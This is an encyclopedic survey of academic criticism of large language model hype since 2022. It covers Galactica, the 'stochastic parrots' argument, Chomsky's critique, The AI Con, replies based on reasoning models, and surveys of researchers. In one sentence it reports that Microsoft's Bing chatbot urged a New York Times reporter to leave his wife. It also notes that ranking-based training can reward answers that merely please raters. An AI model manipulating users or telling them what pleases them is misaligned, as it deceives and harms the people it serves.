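# Academic Researchers and "AI Hype": Scepticism about Large Language Models since 2022

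## What "AI hype" means and how the argument began in 2022

Academic critics of "AI hype" are university researchers who dispute what companies, journalists, politicians and other researchers claim about artificial intelligence. Since late 2022 most of their criticism has concerned large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Linguists, computer scientists, sociologists and mathematicians have written books, open letters and surveys, and some have run experiments. Some critics reject the models altogether, while others use them every week and object only to the advertising. Academics who use the models in their own research often reply that the critics are out of date. People on different sides also mean different things by "hype".

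### What a language model does

An LLM predicts the next piece of text. Engineers train it on a very large body of writing, repeatedly adjusting it so that its guess at the next word or part of a word comes closer to the one that actually follows. To answer a question, the program makes one prediction, adds it to the text and predicts again. *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality* (JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues, 2022), an article in the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write for one another, gives an example of how this can go wrong. If a user types the start of a sentence about why Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada, the model will explain the invasion, because nothing in the procedure checks whether it happened. Researchers call such fluent falsehoods "hallucinations". The example fits a 2022 model without further training or tools. Companies now also train their models to follow instructions,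 and many chatbots can search the web, so developers can counter the tendency to hallucinate, with varying success.

A chatbot returns text, and the user decides what to do with it. An agent is an LLM that can use tools, so it can run a program, read the error message, edit the file and try again, over many steps, without a person intervening. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programming. A finding about a chatbot that answers in one go may not apply to an agent that can run the calculation and correct its mistakes.

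### Hype as scholars of science define it

In *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) defines hype as inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of some science or technology, or of the evidence for those benefits, which hides risks or invites conclusions that the evidence does not support. She specifies inappropriate exaggeration because nearly every scientific claim goes somewhat beyond its evidence. A speaker can hype something without lying or saying anything false. In June 2016, for example, the Washington Post reported on a stem-cell trial under a headline about "stunned" researchers and a stroke patient who could walk again. The trial had eighteen patients, six of whom suffered serious adverse effects, and its design could test for safety but not for benefit. The article mentioned the trial's size and purpose, but Intemann faults it because the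 framing would lead lay readers to think that the treatment worked.

In her account, deciding what is "inappropriate" takes two value judgements. The first is which goals of communication matter most to the audience. A hopeful sentence may be acceptable in a grant application, which experts read and can discount, but not in a newspaper. The second is how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of being wrong. So two professors could agree on every fact about an LLM and still disagree about whether a vice-chancellor's speech on it was hype, if one fears wasted money and the other fears students leaving unprepared.

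*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), which names the AI research community itself as a main source of hype, defines hype more strictly as any claim about performance or capability that lacks rigorous empirical or theoretical support. This definition is easier to apply because it does not depend on the audience. But it judges a claim by the evidence available at the time, so a statement can be hype when a company makes it and true a year later. This has happened often enough with LLMs to cause considerable confusion, as critics and their opponents cite the same statement.

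Sociologists have asked what such promises do, whether or not they come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, propose looking "at" the future instead of "into" it, by studying how people use talk of the future to raise money and coordinate work before a technology has shown any practical value. Their case was the transplanting of animal organs into people, a field with high expectations but few treatments. They draw on the sociologist Harro van Lente, who describes a technological promise as a kind of unspoken contract that attracts attention, steers effort and makes actions legitimate. When the promise fails, the people who relied on it lose money or reputation. Brown and Michael add that people judge new promises by their memory of old ones.

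### Earlier critics of AI

AI had prominent critics long before 2022. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, compared AI research to alchemy in a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that human skill does not reduce to rules. In 1973 the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He found that methods that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones, which had far too many possibilities to search. British funding for AI shrank afterwards. Both men were largely right about the programs of their day, but Dreyfus had also belittled chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one.

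The argument had resumed before ChatGPT existed. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, published in June 2022, argued that many AI products on the market do not work as their sellers claim. It cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who popularised the term "snake oil" for such products.

### Critihype and underclaiming

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "critihype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on hype and feeds it. The critic accepts a company's boast as true and presents it as a threat. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers claim, discusses an example. The US senator Jeff Merkley worried that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The paper objects that this warning accepts the manufacturers' main claim, that the software can read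 emotions at all, and so may speed its use in hiring and criminal investigation.

That objection works only because there are strong grounds to doubt that the software can read emotions. If it could, the senator's warning would be sensible. The same applies to LLMs. Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* extends Vinsel's term to warnings that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but the term fits only if the feared abilities are out of reach, and applying it doesn't show that they are.

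The reverse error is to describe a system's abilities as weaker than the evidence shows. Samuel Bowman, a language-technology researcher at New York University, calls this "underclaiming", and *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) shows how it spreads through careless citation. In 2017 two researchers altered the passages in a reading-comprehension test in ways that fooled programs but not people, and the best program's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the altered test, halving the error rate. Yet a prize-winning paper of 2020 cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

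Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None had examined a model released after summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a Google model from 2018. He grants that careful analysis takes time, but a reader who compares the successes of this year's models with the published failures of models three years older will get a false picture. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state which kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

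His main concern is practical. A company that sees a system working for its own purposes will stop listening to researchers who insist that it does not work, and will then ignore them when they correctly say that it is biased. Downplaying present abilities also leaves governments and researchers less ready for stronger systems. Intemann uses a related term, "alarmism", for inappropriate exaggeration of risks. Critihype is close to alarmism, whereas underclaiming makes the technology look less capable than it is, and the same critic can be guilty of both critihype and underclaiming.

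### Galactica, November 2022

On 15 November 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a demonstration of Galactica, an LLM that it had trained on data including 48 million scientific papers. Meta said that the model could summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles and scientific code. The accompanying paper reported that Galactica beat other models at tasks such as recalling equations and predicting the products of chemical reactions.

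Members of the public could type anything into Galactica. Users obtained an article on the history of bears in space, references to nonexistent papers attributed to real scientists, and a review of the health benefits of eating crushed glass. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked about subjects he knew well and judged the results dangerous. JPxG and colleagues quote his prediction: "This text will slip into real scientific submissions." Snoswell and Burgess (2022), of Queensland University of Technology, report in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that they also tested it on their own fields. Galactica used the right vocabulary but got details wrong, such as mixing up related algorithms. They argued that a tool is no use as an explainer if only an expert can check its explanations.

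The examples showed a real fault, but they were limited evidence. Critics did not measure how often the model erred, and users had sought out some of the examples for their absurdity. Meta's tests did measure error rates, but on short questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence of whether the model can write a sound review article.

Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote on Twitter: "It’s no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, responded on his blog in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work he hypes* (2022). He pointed out that Meta itself, not its critics, had removed the program, and that LeCun had told the public on release day that Galactica would generate a paper with relevant references and formulas.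 Gelman's complaint was about how a scientist should treat criticism. In the comments he also called such programs "really cool", regretted the withdrawal and wrote that something can be "simultaneously over-hyped and still very impressive".

A year later, Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, gave the company's account in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). She said that Galactica was a research project, that the gap between expectation and research had been "too big", and that the model hallucinated less than others because of its scientific training. Her account is hard to reconcile with the company's advertising, which had offered Galactica to researchers and students as a shortcut.

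### How ChatGPT got hyped

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Galactica's withdrawal. It hallucinated too, but by February 2023 it had 100 million users. In *Ask Me Anything* (2026), Jascha Bareis, a political scientist at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, tries to explain the enthusiasm. He searched the websites of six chatbots, statements by seventeen prominent figures in technology and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024 for recurring motifs. He defines hype as a social dynamic that people create by staging and circulating an exaggerated and implausible promise of value. In his view, the promoters are not necessarily lying, since they do not much care whether what they say is true.

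Bareis finds four building blocks. The first is "strategic ignorance", in which companies presented a text predictor as a store of knowledge. OpenAI's page invited visitors to "Ask me anything" when the program could not yet look anything up. The chat format reinforced this impression because people readily sense a person behind a conversation, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum noticed in 1966 with ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements into questions. The second, "the weird and eerie", covers stories such as a New York Times reporter's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which urged him to leave his wife. The third, "the battle", is the picture of technology giants in a race. The New York Times promoted this picture more than the executives did, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that the word "race" worried him. The last, "crossing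 the line of the normal", includes two public statements from 2023, one calling for a six-month pause in training the strongest models and the other ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction phrase in a speech that September.

The study is persuasive on how the attention built up, and its finding about the newspaper is evidence against the view that companies generated all of it. It is less persuasive as proof of exaggeration. Bareis defines a hyped promise as an implausible one, but he analyses rhetoric and does not test programs. He calls the promises implausible because he holds that LLMs only map statistical patterns in text and understand nothing, the argument for which the phrase "stochastic parrots" became famous. He also says that the providers failed to make the limits clear,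 whereas VentureBeat notes that OpenAI openly admitted the hallucinations in its launch announcement. Both can be true, since far more people saw the chat window than the announcement.

His treatment of the extinction warnings raises a harder problem, because two of the figures in his sample, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are academics who helped invent the methods behind these systems, and whether their warnings are hype depends on whether the danger is real. Bareis advises critics to deny promoters a stage and attack their standing to speak, since arguing with the content only brings it more attention, but critics who followed this advice would have no way to notice when an interested party was right.

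### Four objections

The academics who objected to Galactica made several complaints at once, and the same complaints have recurred together in most disputes since. Snoswell and Burgess made all of them in one short article.

They say that the model gets things wrong. This objection is about capability, and a test can settle it for a given model at a given date. Galactica confused algorithms, but anyone who cites that against a later system has to run the test again on that system, as Bowman argues.

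They also compared Meta's claims for the model with what users found. This objection is about how people make claims and how they respond when others check them. Gelman's post makes almost entirely this kind of objection. Building a better model later does not answer it, because that does not change whether a promise went beyond the evidence in 2022. Publishing failures along with successes would answer it.

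Other objections to the industry concern who holds power over the technology and who suffers its ill effects, including people harmed by biased output. Snoswell and Burgess note that Meta dissolved its Responsible Innovation team in 2022, and that in 2020 Google pushed out an author of an influential paper on the risks of language models. These objections can become more pressing as models improve, because more people will use the products.

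The remaining objection is that the tools damage scholarship or learning. Snoswell and Burgess feared that fake papers would flood overworked peer reviewers, that students would plagiarise, and that automatic citation suggestions would favour authors who are already widely cited. Black predicted that the text would be wrong and hard to detect. Better models make fewer errors, but their writing is also harder to tell from a scientist's own, so reviewers are less likely to catch the errors that remain.

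## "Stochastic parrots" and The AI Con: the argument from how the models work

The most cited sceptical argument about LLMs rests on how the models are built, whereas critics usually report tasks that a model has failed. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, developed the argument with colleagues in 2020 and 2021, and the phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from it. They argue that an LLM learns from the form of text, that is, the words and their order, while the meaning of a text lies in its connection to something outside the text. An LLM therefore has no access to meaning, and readers supply any sense they find in its output. If the argument is sound, a larger model of the same kind will have the same limitation.

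### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) criticised researchers for describing BERT and similar models as "understanding" language. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and "communicative intents", the purposes for which people use expressions. Formally, it is a set of pairs M ⊆ E × I, where each pair (e, i) matches an expression e with an intent i that it can evoke. Understanding means recovering i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a real window. Training text contains the expressions without the intents, so a model that learns from text alone has only the e from each pair.

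They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, the octopus does not know what rope or coconuts are, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar exchanges. A accepts the reply only because she assumes that whoever sent it meant something. Later, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, and A would discover the deception if she survived long enough. Bender and Koller gave the same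 request to GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, which replied, "You’re not going to get away with this!"

In a second hypothetical example, engineers train a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never show it what any program does when it runs. They then ask the model to execute a program. Bender and Koller admit that this test is unfair, and say that this is their point, since the training data lack the necessary information. Colleagues objected that GitHub also holds unit tests, which state the output that code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner equipped to interpret these tests could pick up some of the meaning of Java. They made similar concessions about training on text paired with photographs and on data in which people have labelled how two sentences relate.

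By Bender and Koller's definition, the octopus does not understand, whatever it says. But they also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people constantly say new things and the octopus would have to memorise an infinite number of messages and replies. That prediction has fared badly. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can explain how to build a catapult. Defenders of the argument can reply that these chatbots have learned from more than text. This is true, but it means that the argument no longer describes the products people use.

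### The parrots paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"), used the point about meaning to warn about products. On 2 December 2020, before the paper appeared, Gebru, co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, announced that Google had fired her after a dispute over it. According to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), web searches for "large language models" rose sharply the following week.

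"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to the probabilities with which the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". It calls such a model a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Bender and colleagues write that coherence is in the eye of the beholder, because people reading a text build a picture of its author and of what the author knows and wants, even when the text has no author. This habit can do harm, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues feared that more fluent systems would produce longer mistranslations with fewer clues that anything was wrong.

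Much of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* does not depend on whether a model understands anything. It cites an estimate that building one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for an average person. It asks why people in the Maldives should bear the climate effects when nobody builds comparable models for Dhivehi, their language. It also argues that text from the internet overrepresents racist and misogynistic views, and that developers should collect only as much data as they can document. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in South Korea, observes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for this whole critique and became a "folk theory" when people reused the phrase as a general account of what LLMs are.

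Bender and colleagues also cited experiments to support their claim that no understanding takes place. In one, BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added altered items that removed verbal cues to the right answer. This is good evidence that BERT was relying on the cues but weak evidence about later models, and people who cite it against those models are underclaiming in Bowman's sense.

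### Chomsky's version

The argument reached a much larger public after ChatGPT was released. In their New York Times essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) called ChatGPT, like other such programs, a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". Noam Chomsky is the most influential linguist of the past seventy years and holds that children are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn. Bender's argument is about meaning, while the essay is mainly about explanation. An intelligent person can describe or predict the fall of a dropped apple, and can also explain that it would not have fallen without gravity. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull argue that machine learning offers only description and prediction, and that its defects are "ineradicable".

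They also made claims that others could check. A program, they wrote, may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with John. Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, pointed out in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024) that current models got this sentence right. They could also reason about what would have happened otherwise, which the essay had said they could not do.

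The essay also stated that LLMs learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, report that Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training GPT-2 models on English and on artificial distortions of it, and that the models did worse the more impossible the language was. Wang and Ma ran a similar experiment with small models, training some on ordinary English, some on English with every sentence reversed, and some on English in which the place of the negation depended on whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. Human grammars do not work by counting words. Prediction error on the reversed text was up to 2.25 times as high as on ordinary English. The counting rule made learning harder on a small set of simple sentences but made almost no difference on a larger body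 of text. Wang and Ma ran each condition only once, so their evidence is slight. Together, the two studies still count against "equal facility" as a general claim, though they leave open whether models learn some rules that no child would.

The essay's moral argument is weaker. Jeffrey Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to alter Mars so that people could live there. It summarised both sides and declined to take one, saying that as an AI it had no personal perspective. The authors compared this to "the banality of evil". But they also wrote that its programmers had restricted what it could say on controversial subjects. The refusal is therefore evidence of OpenAI's choices, but little evidence of what a text predictor could do without them.

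The dispute between Chomsky and Piantadosi is largely about how people acquire language, so it does not settle whether a chatbot can summarise a paper. Piantadosi argues that LLMs learned grammar without any of the innate rules that Chomsky's followers considered necessary. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) replied in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than LLMs are trained on, and that a theory has to explain this. Piantadosi accepts that the difference is at least a few thousandfold, but cites work in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words captured most features of grammar.

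### Bullshit as a technical term

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow proposed that "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is the accurate word for what ChatGPT produces. A liar wants the listener to believe something false, while a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. The Glasgow philosophers distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. Hard bullshit requires intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether a program can have any, so the three firmly claim only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind.

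They prefer this word to "hallucination" because someone who hallucinates is misperceiving the world, which suggests that better information would correct the program's errors. In their view it had not. ChatGPT still made mistakes when developers connected it to Wolfram Alpha, a program for mathematics, partly because it wrote poor queries. They concede that OpenAI was planning to train its models to reason step by step, but they doubt that this would solve the problem completely, or that the result would still be an LLM and not "some broader form of AI". This limits their thesis to programs that only predict text.

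### The AI Con

Bender took the argument to general readers with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who formerly worked in Google's Ethical AI team and is now director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Since 2022 they have run a podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which began with them mocking a Google researcher's long blog post live, line by line. In *The AI Con* (2025), they aim to make the public and decision-makers "resistant to hype". They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines", a term that reflects the 2020 argument because a machine can push out text without anyone saying anything.

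Large parts of the book are not about LLMs. The opening chapter describes a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked the participants for their p(doom), an estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Bender and Hanna dismiss such figures as fantasy that distracts lawmakers from people whom automated systems have already harmed. Detroit police arrested one of these people, Robert Williams, in front of his young daughters in January 2020 after a face-matching program confused him with a thief. Police held another, Porcha Woodruff, for eleven hours when she was eight months pregnant, again because of a false match. Later chapters deal with work, health care, art, journalism and science. A review in Eye magazine quotes Bender and Hanna's complaint that enthusiasts treat science as a matter of ideas alone "rather than communities of practice".

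In an interview with GeekWire, a technology news site, they advised readers to ask what a product automates, how its makers built it, whether they paid the workers involved fairly, and whether the tests of the product resemble the real task. They also recommend "strategic refusal", which means declining to give data to these products or to use what they produce, and relying on trusted sources instead. They encourage readers to laugh at inflated claims, which they call "ridicule as praxis". They want rules that make companies disclose and answer for automated decisions, and they praise unions such as the Writers Guild of America, which won a say over such tools after its strike in 2023.

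Bender told GeekWire that she would never call anything about AI good, because she does not regard AI as one thing and thinks people should judge each use of automation separately. She had rejected every use of generative AI she had considered. Dialogue for minor characters in video games came closest to being acceptable, since it need not be factually true, but she rejected that too because the characters might be bigoted.

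### Do the models still learn only from text?

The premise that an LLM is trained only on form was accurate for GPT-2 but is not for present chatbots. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) describe how companies now train a model further after it has learned to predict text. Companies first train it on step-by-step solutions that people have written. People then rank the model's answers, a second program learns to imitate the rankings, and engineers adjust the model so that it scores well with that program. More recently, companies have also rewarded models when a checker confirms that an answer is correct, for instance in mathematics or programming. This feedback supplies much of what was missing from the Java example, where the model never learned what programs do. Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests implies that such a model could learn some of the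 meaning of Java.

Training on human rankings responds to the premise less well. A ranking carries information from outside the text, because it records that a person approved of an answer. But people may approve of a fluent falsehood, so this training can reward whatever convinces the person ranking. The Glasgow philosophers' word, "bullshit", arguably fits this process better than it fits plain text prediction, which does not train a model to please anyone.

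Bender and colleagues had already offered a possible reply in a 2021 footnote. They wrote that steering a model's output is not the same as giving it communicative intent, and that one way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. No training method makes a program accountable, so this form of the argument holds however much the models improve. But it is now an argument about responsibility, and it can no longer be used to predict what a model will fail to do.

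Learning from the prompt raises a different difficulty for the octopus story. A user can give a chatbot a few worked examples, and the model will often handle a new case in the same way, with no further training. Bender and Koller discuss a simple relative of this, in which typing "tl;dr" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after a passage led a model to summarise it. They allow that the model may have found summaries without understanding them, or that the cue may have given it information beyond form. On either interpretation, a model that picks up a new task from a short prompt does not need the infinite list of memorised replies that they thought the octopus would need.

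Hendrik Kempt, a philosopher at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, and Alon Lavie, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that the parrot metaphor suited earlier models but is misleading for reasoning models. Companies train these models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the first, to write out intermediate steps, check them and change course before answering. Unlike a parrot, a reasoning model uses the text it has just written to decide what to do next. Kempt and Lavie also cite a mathematical result that transformers, the usual design for LLMs, can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write out steps than when they answer in one go. They add that the metaphor is dangerous, because people who think of a chatbot as a parrot may underestimate its risks and see less need for regulation.

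They concede to Bender that the models lack common sense and grounding in the world, which makes their reasoning brittle, and that the models' indifference to truth still resembles a parrot's. They ran no tests themselves, so their case rests on how the models work and on achievements that other researchers have reported. How far the models can reason became a separate dispute in 2025, over tests on puzzles. The paper's best point is that "ontological determinations are not determinations about prowess", meaning that a difference in kind between LLM output and human speech does not show that the output is worse.

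A defender of the metaphor may answer that a reasoning model still produces one piece of text after another. Lin agrees, but says it is a mistake to treat a fact about each step as an account of the whole system. An agent that runs a program and reads the result is still predicting text, but it can detect that its first answer was wrong.

### What models learn about language

The other reply concerns what goes on inside the models. Piantadosi cites studies that examined the internal states of language models as they processed sentences and found structures much like the tree diagrams that linguists draw. On SyntaxGym, a set of tests of English grammar, a version of GPT-2 was right in nearly 90 per cent of cases. The models acquired the grammar without anyone programming it in, because it helps to predict the next word.

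He uses an example from physics to explain how prediction can do this. Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance, r, or to its square. She can put both possibilities into one formula, F = α(1/r) + (1 − α)(1/r²), and find the value of α that best fits her measurements. If that value is close to 0, the data favour the inverse-square law. In his view, training an LLM works in the same way, except that billions of adjustable numbers replace α and cover a vast range of possible theories of language. He admits that researchers cannot easily tell which theory the training has selected, and do not deeply understand the models' internal representations.

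None of this does much to weaken Bender and Koller's argument, because grammar is form and they never denied that a model could learn it. They also granted that models capture which words are similar in meaning, but called this "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". Piantadosi defines meaning differently, following philosophers who hold that a word's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. On this view, knowing what "aunt" means is largely a matter of knowing how it relates to "sister", "parent" and "child", and a model can learn such relations from text. He also cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model just a few labelled examples and could then line up its internal map of words with the real world, in simple domains such as colours or directions. The experiment does not settle the dispute, which is about how to define meaning. Piantadosi can say that the model had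 already learned nearly everything from text, and Bender and Koller can say that it still needed the labels.

### Not understanding and not being useful

Bender's position on understanding has not softened. "We know that they don't understand," she said on a New Books Network podcast about *The AI Con*. She and Hanna wrote the book in late 2024, when reasoning models were only months old, but higher benchmark scores would not change her mind, because she thinks the way engineers build LLMs rules out understanding. Under the 2020 definition, her position is consistent and no benchmark can refute it.

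The book depends on readers inferring from how the models work that they aren't useful, which is a separate claim. In Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond the Hype*, Bender and Hanna explain that people use language in almost every activity, so a machine that mimics language can seem about to provide medical diagnoses or personal tutoring. This is a good explanation of why people might be fooled, but it doesn't show that they are unless diagnosis or tutoring requires an understanding that mimicry cannot replace. That has to be established separately for each job.

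Bender and Koller saw this gap in 2020. They considered programs that learn to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translated sentence. If such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their thesis, but one could conclude instead that accurate translation does not require understanding. One could say the same of programming or summarising. The thesis about meaning would then survive, but it would give no reason to expect the tools to fail. Bender and Koller end their paper by saying that what models learn is "very useful in applications", and Chomsky and colleagues allowed that language models can help with computer programming.

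People can test whether a model is useful by checking that a translation is right or that a program runs. A charitable reader may supply meaning to a vague paragraph, but faulty code will still fail its tests. The results differ between tasks and change as the models do. In one early test, ChatGPT supplied five references for a text on biology, and none of the papers existed. That was a serious failure, but the test is too old to be good evidence about a current system that searches the literature. The wrongful arrests in Detroit show what can happen when police trust a face-matching program, but they are not evidence about chatbots, as Bender's own objection to treating AI as one thing implies. Hanna also points to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add about 0.05 per cent a year to productivity for ten years. His forecast is for a whole economy and is compatible with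 large benefits in a few occupations.

Bender and Hanna make a stronger case when they ask whether a product's tests resemble the work it is supposed to do, who suffers from its mistakes, and whether employers will use it to make jobs worse. These questions do not depend on a theory of meaning. Adopters have tended to attack the book for its judgement of what the models can do, as Alexander Kustov did in an essay urging academics to wake up on AI.

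### Linguists in October 2026

Linguists disagree about the argument, which came out of their own field. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) says that models learn real linguistic structure and that language scientists ignore them "at our peril". It attributes the opposite approach, dismissing traditional theory, to Piantadosi and others. In *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success* (2025), Sophie Hao of New York University responds to a paper that portrayed Chomsky's branch of the field as in crisis and prescribed more rigour. Hao thinks the crisis has little to do with rigour and reflects the limited social ambitions of Chomsky's followers.

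By the autumn of 2026 linguists were also divided over whether to use the tools at all. In *Linguists don't agree about AI*, a blog post of 6 October, the Berkeley linguist Amy Rose Deal (2026) lists uses that some of her colleagues accept and others reject, including putting AI-generated text into papers, job applications or recommendation letters, asking chatbots to explain a topic or find references, and showing AI-generated images in class. She bases this on conversations and on what linguists write online, so she can show that linguists disagree but not how many are on each side. She mentions that some colleagues, all strongly in favour of AI, dispute even this description.

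Some journals have responded by requiring authors to declare their use of AI. *Language*, one of the field's leading journals, asks for the name and version of the tool, the dates of use where possible and a full description of what the author did with it. Deal expects the effect to depend on how prominent the declarations are, and compares them to labels on genetically modified food, which shoppers can easily miss. A long declaration may put readers off. Some linguists, a few of them powerful, will think less of a paper or its author because of AI-generated text, and she warns that junior scholars have the most reason to worry about this.

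Deal says that linguists feel most strongly about generated text because they regard writing as part of a scholarly discussion and care how a colleague arrived at the words. She quotes the philosophy blog Daily Nous, which bans comments composed by AI because its readers expect "that the words they are using are their own". The parrots paper makes a similar point about accountability, and the objection would still apply to a model that understood every word it wrote.

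## AI researchers on hype in their own field: the AAAI and UCL surveys

Since 2022 several groups have surveyed AI researchers, most of them academics, and many respondents shared some of the doubts that Bender and Hanna raise in *The AI Con*. The most common doubt concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Few respondents thought AI useless, however, and they may not be typical of the field.

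### Language researchers before ChatGPT

In May and June 2022 Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that produced LLMs, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Samuel Bowman, who had warned against underclaiming the year before, was a co-author. The team advertised the survey by email, on Twitter and at a conference, and 480 people completed it. They analysed the responses of the 327 who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of everyone who met that condition. Nearly three quarters of the 327 worked in universities and more than half in the United States. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and then guessed how many of their colleagues would.

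One statement, on Bender and Koller's question, was that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Fifty-one per cent agreed, and respondents had guessed, on average, that 49 per cent would. The statement is easy to agree with because it covers future models and requires little understanding, so the half who disagreed held a position close to Bender's. Agreement rose to 67 per cent when the training could also include images or data from sensors, which fits Bender and Koller's concession about photographs. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined. Among respondents in the United States 61 per cent agreed with the text-only statement, against 31 per cent in Europe. Researchers on both continents read much the same papers, so they may have meant different things by the word.

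Researchers overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling, which means building larger versions of existing systems with more data and computing power. Respondents guessed that 47 per cent would agree that scaling up established techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did, the widest gap in the survey. Those who doubted scaling in 2022 probably thought they were in the minority, although five in six respondents shared their doubt. Yet 57 per cent called recent work on large models a significant step towards AGI, and 36 per cent thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as a nuclear war. Respondents were also sceptical of research in their own field, with 67 per cent saying that most of it was of dubious scientific value.

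### The AAAI panel of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main professional societies, published *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (AAAI 2025) in March 2025. The society's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, organised the report and chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked on 17 topics from summer 2024, mostly in monthly online calls. AAAI also surveyed the wider community and received 475 responses. Two thirds of the respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19 per cent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

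The best-known result is that 76 per cent thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported this as 76 per cent of 475 respondents, but the percentage is probably based on fewer people, because respondents could skip topics. For instance, slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI that acts in the physical world.

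Only 36 per cent of respondents answered the questions on hype, which are in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The chapter describes repeated AI bubbles since researchers named the field in 1956, some of which ended in an "AI winter", when funding dried up. According to the chapter, hype now reaches the general public, most of whom are meeting AI for the first time and cannot judge the claims. One of its examples is social scientists' work to prepare for truck drivers losing their jobs, prompted by forecasts of self-driving trucks that did not arrive on time.

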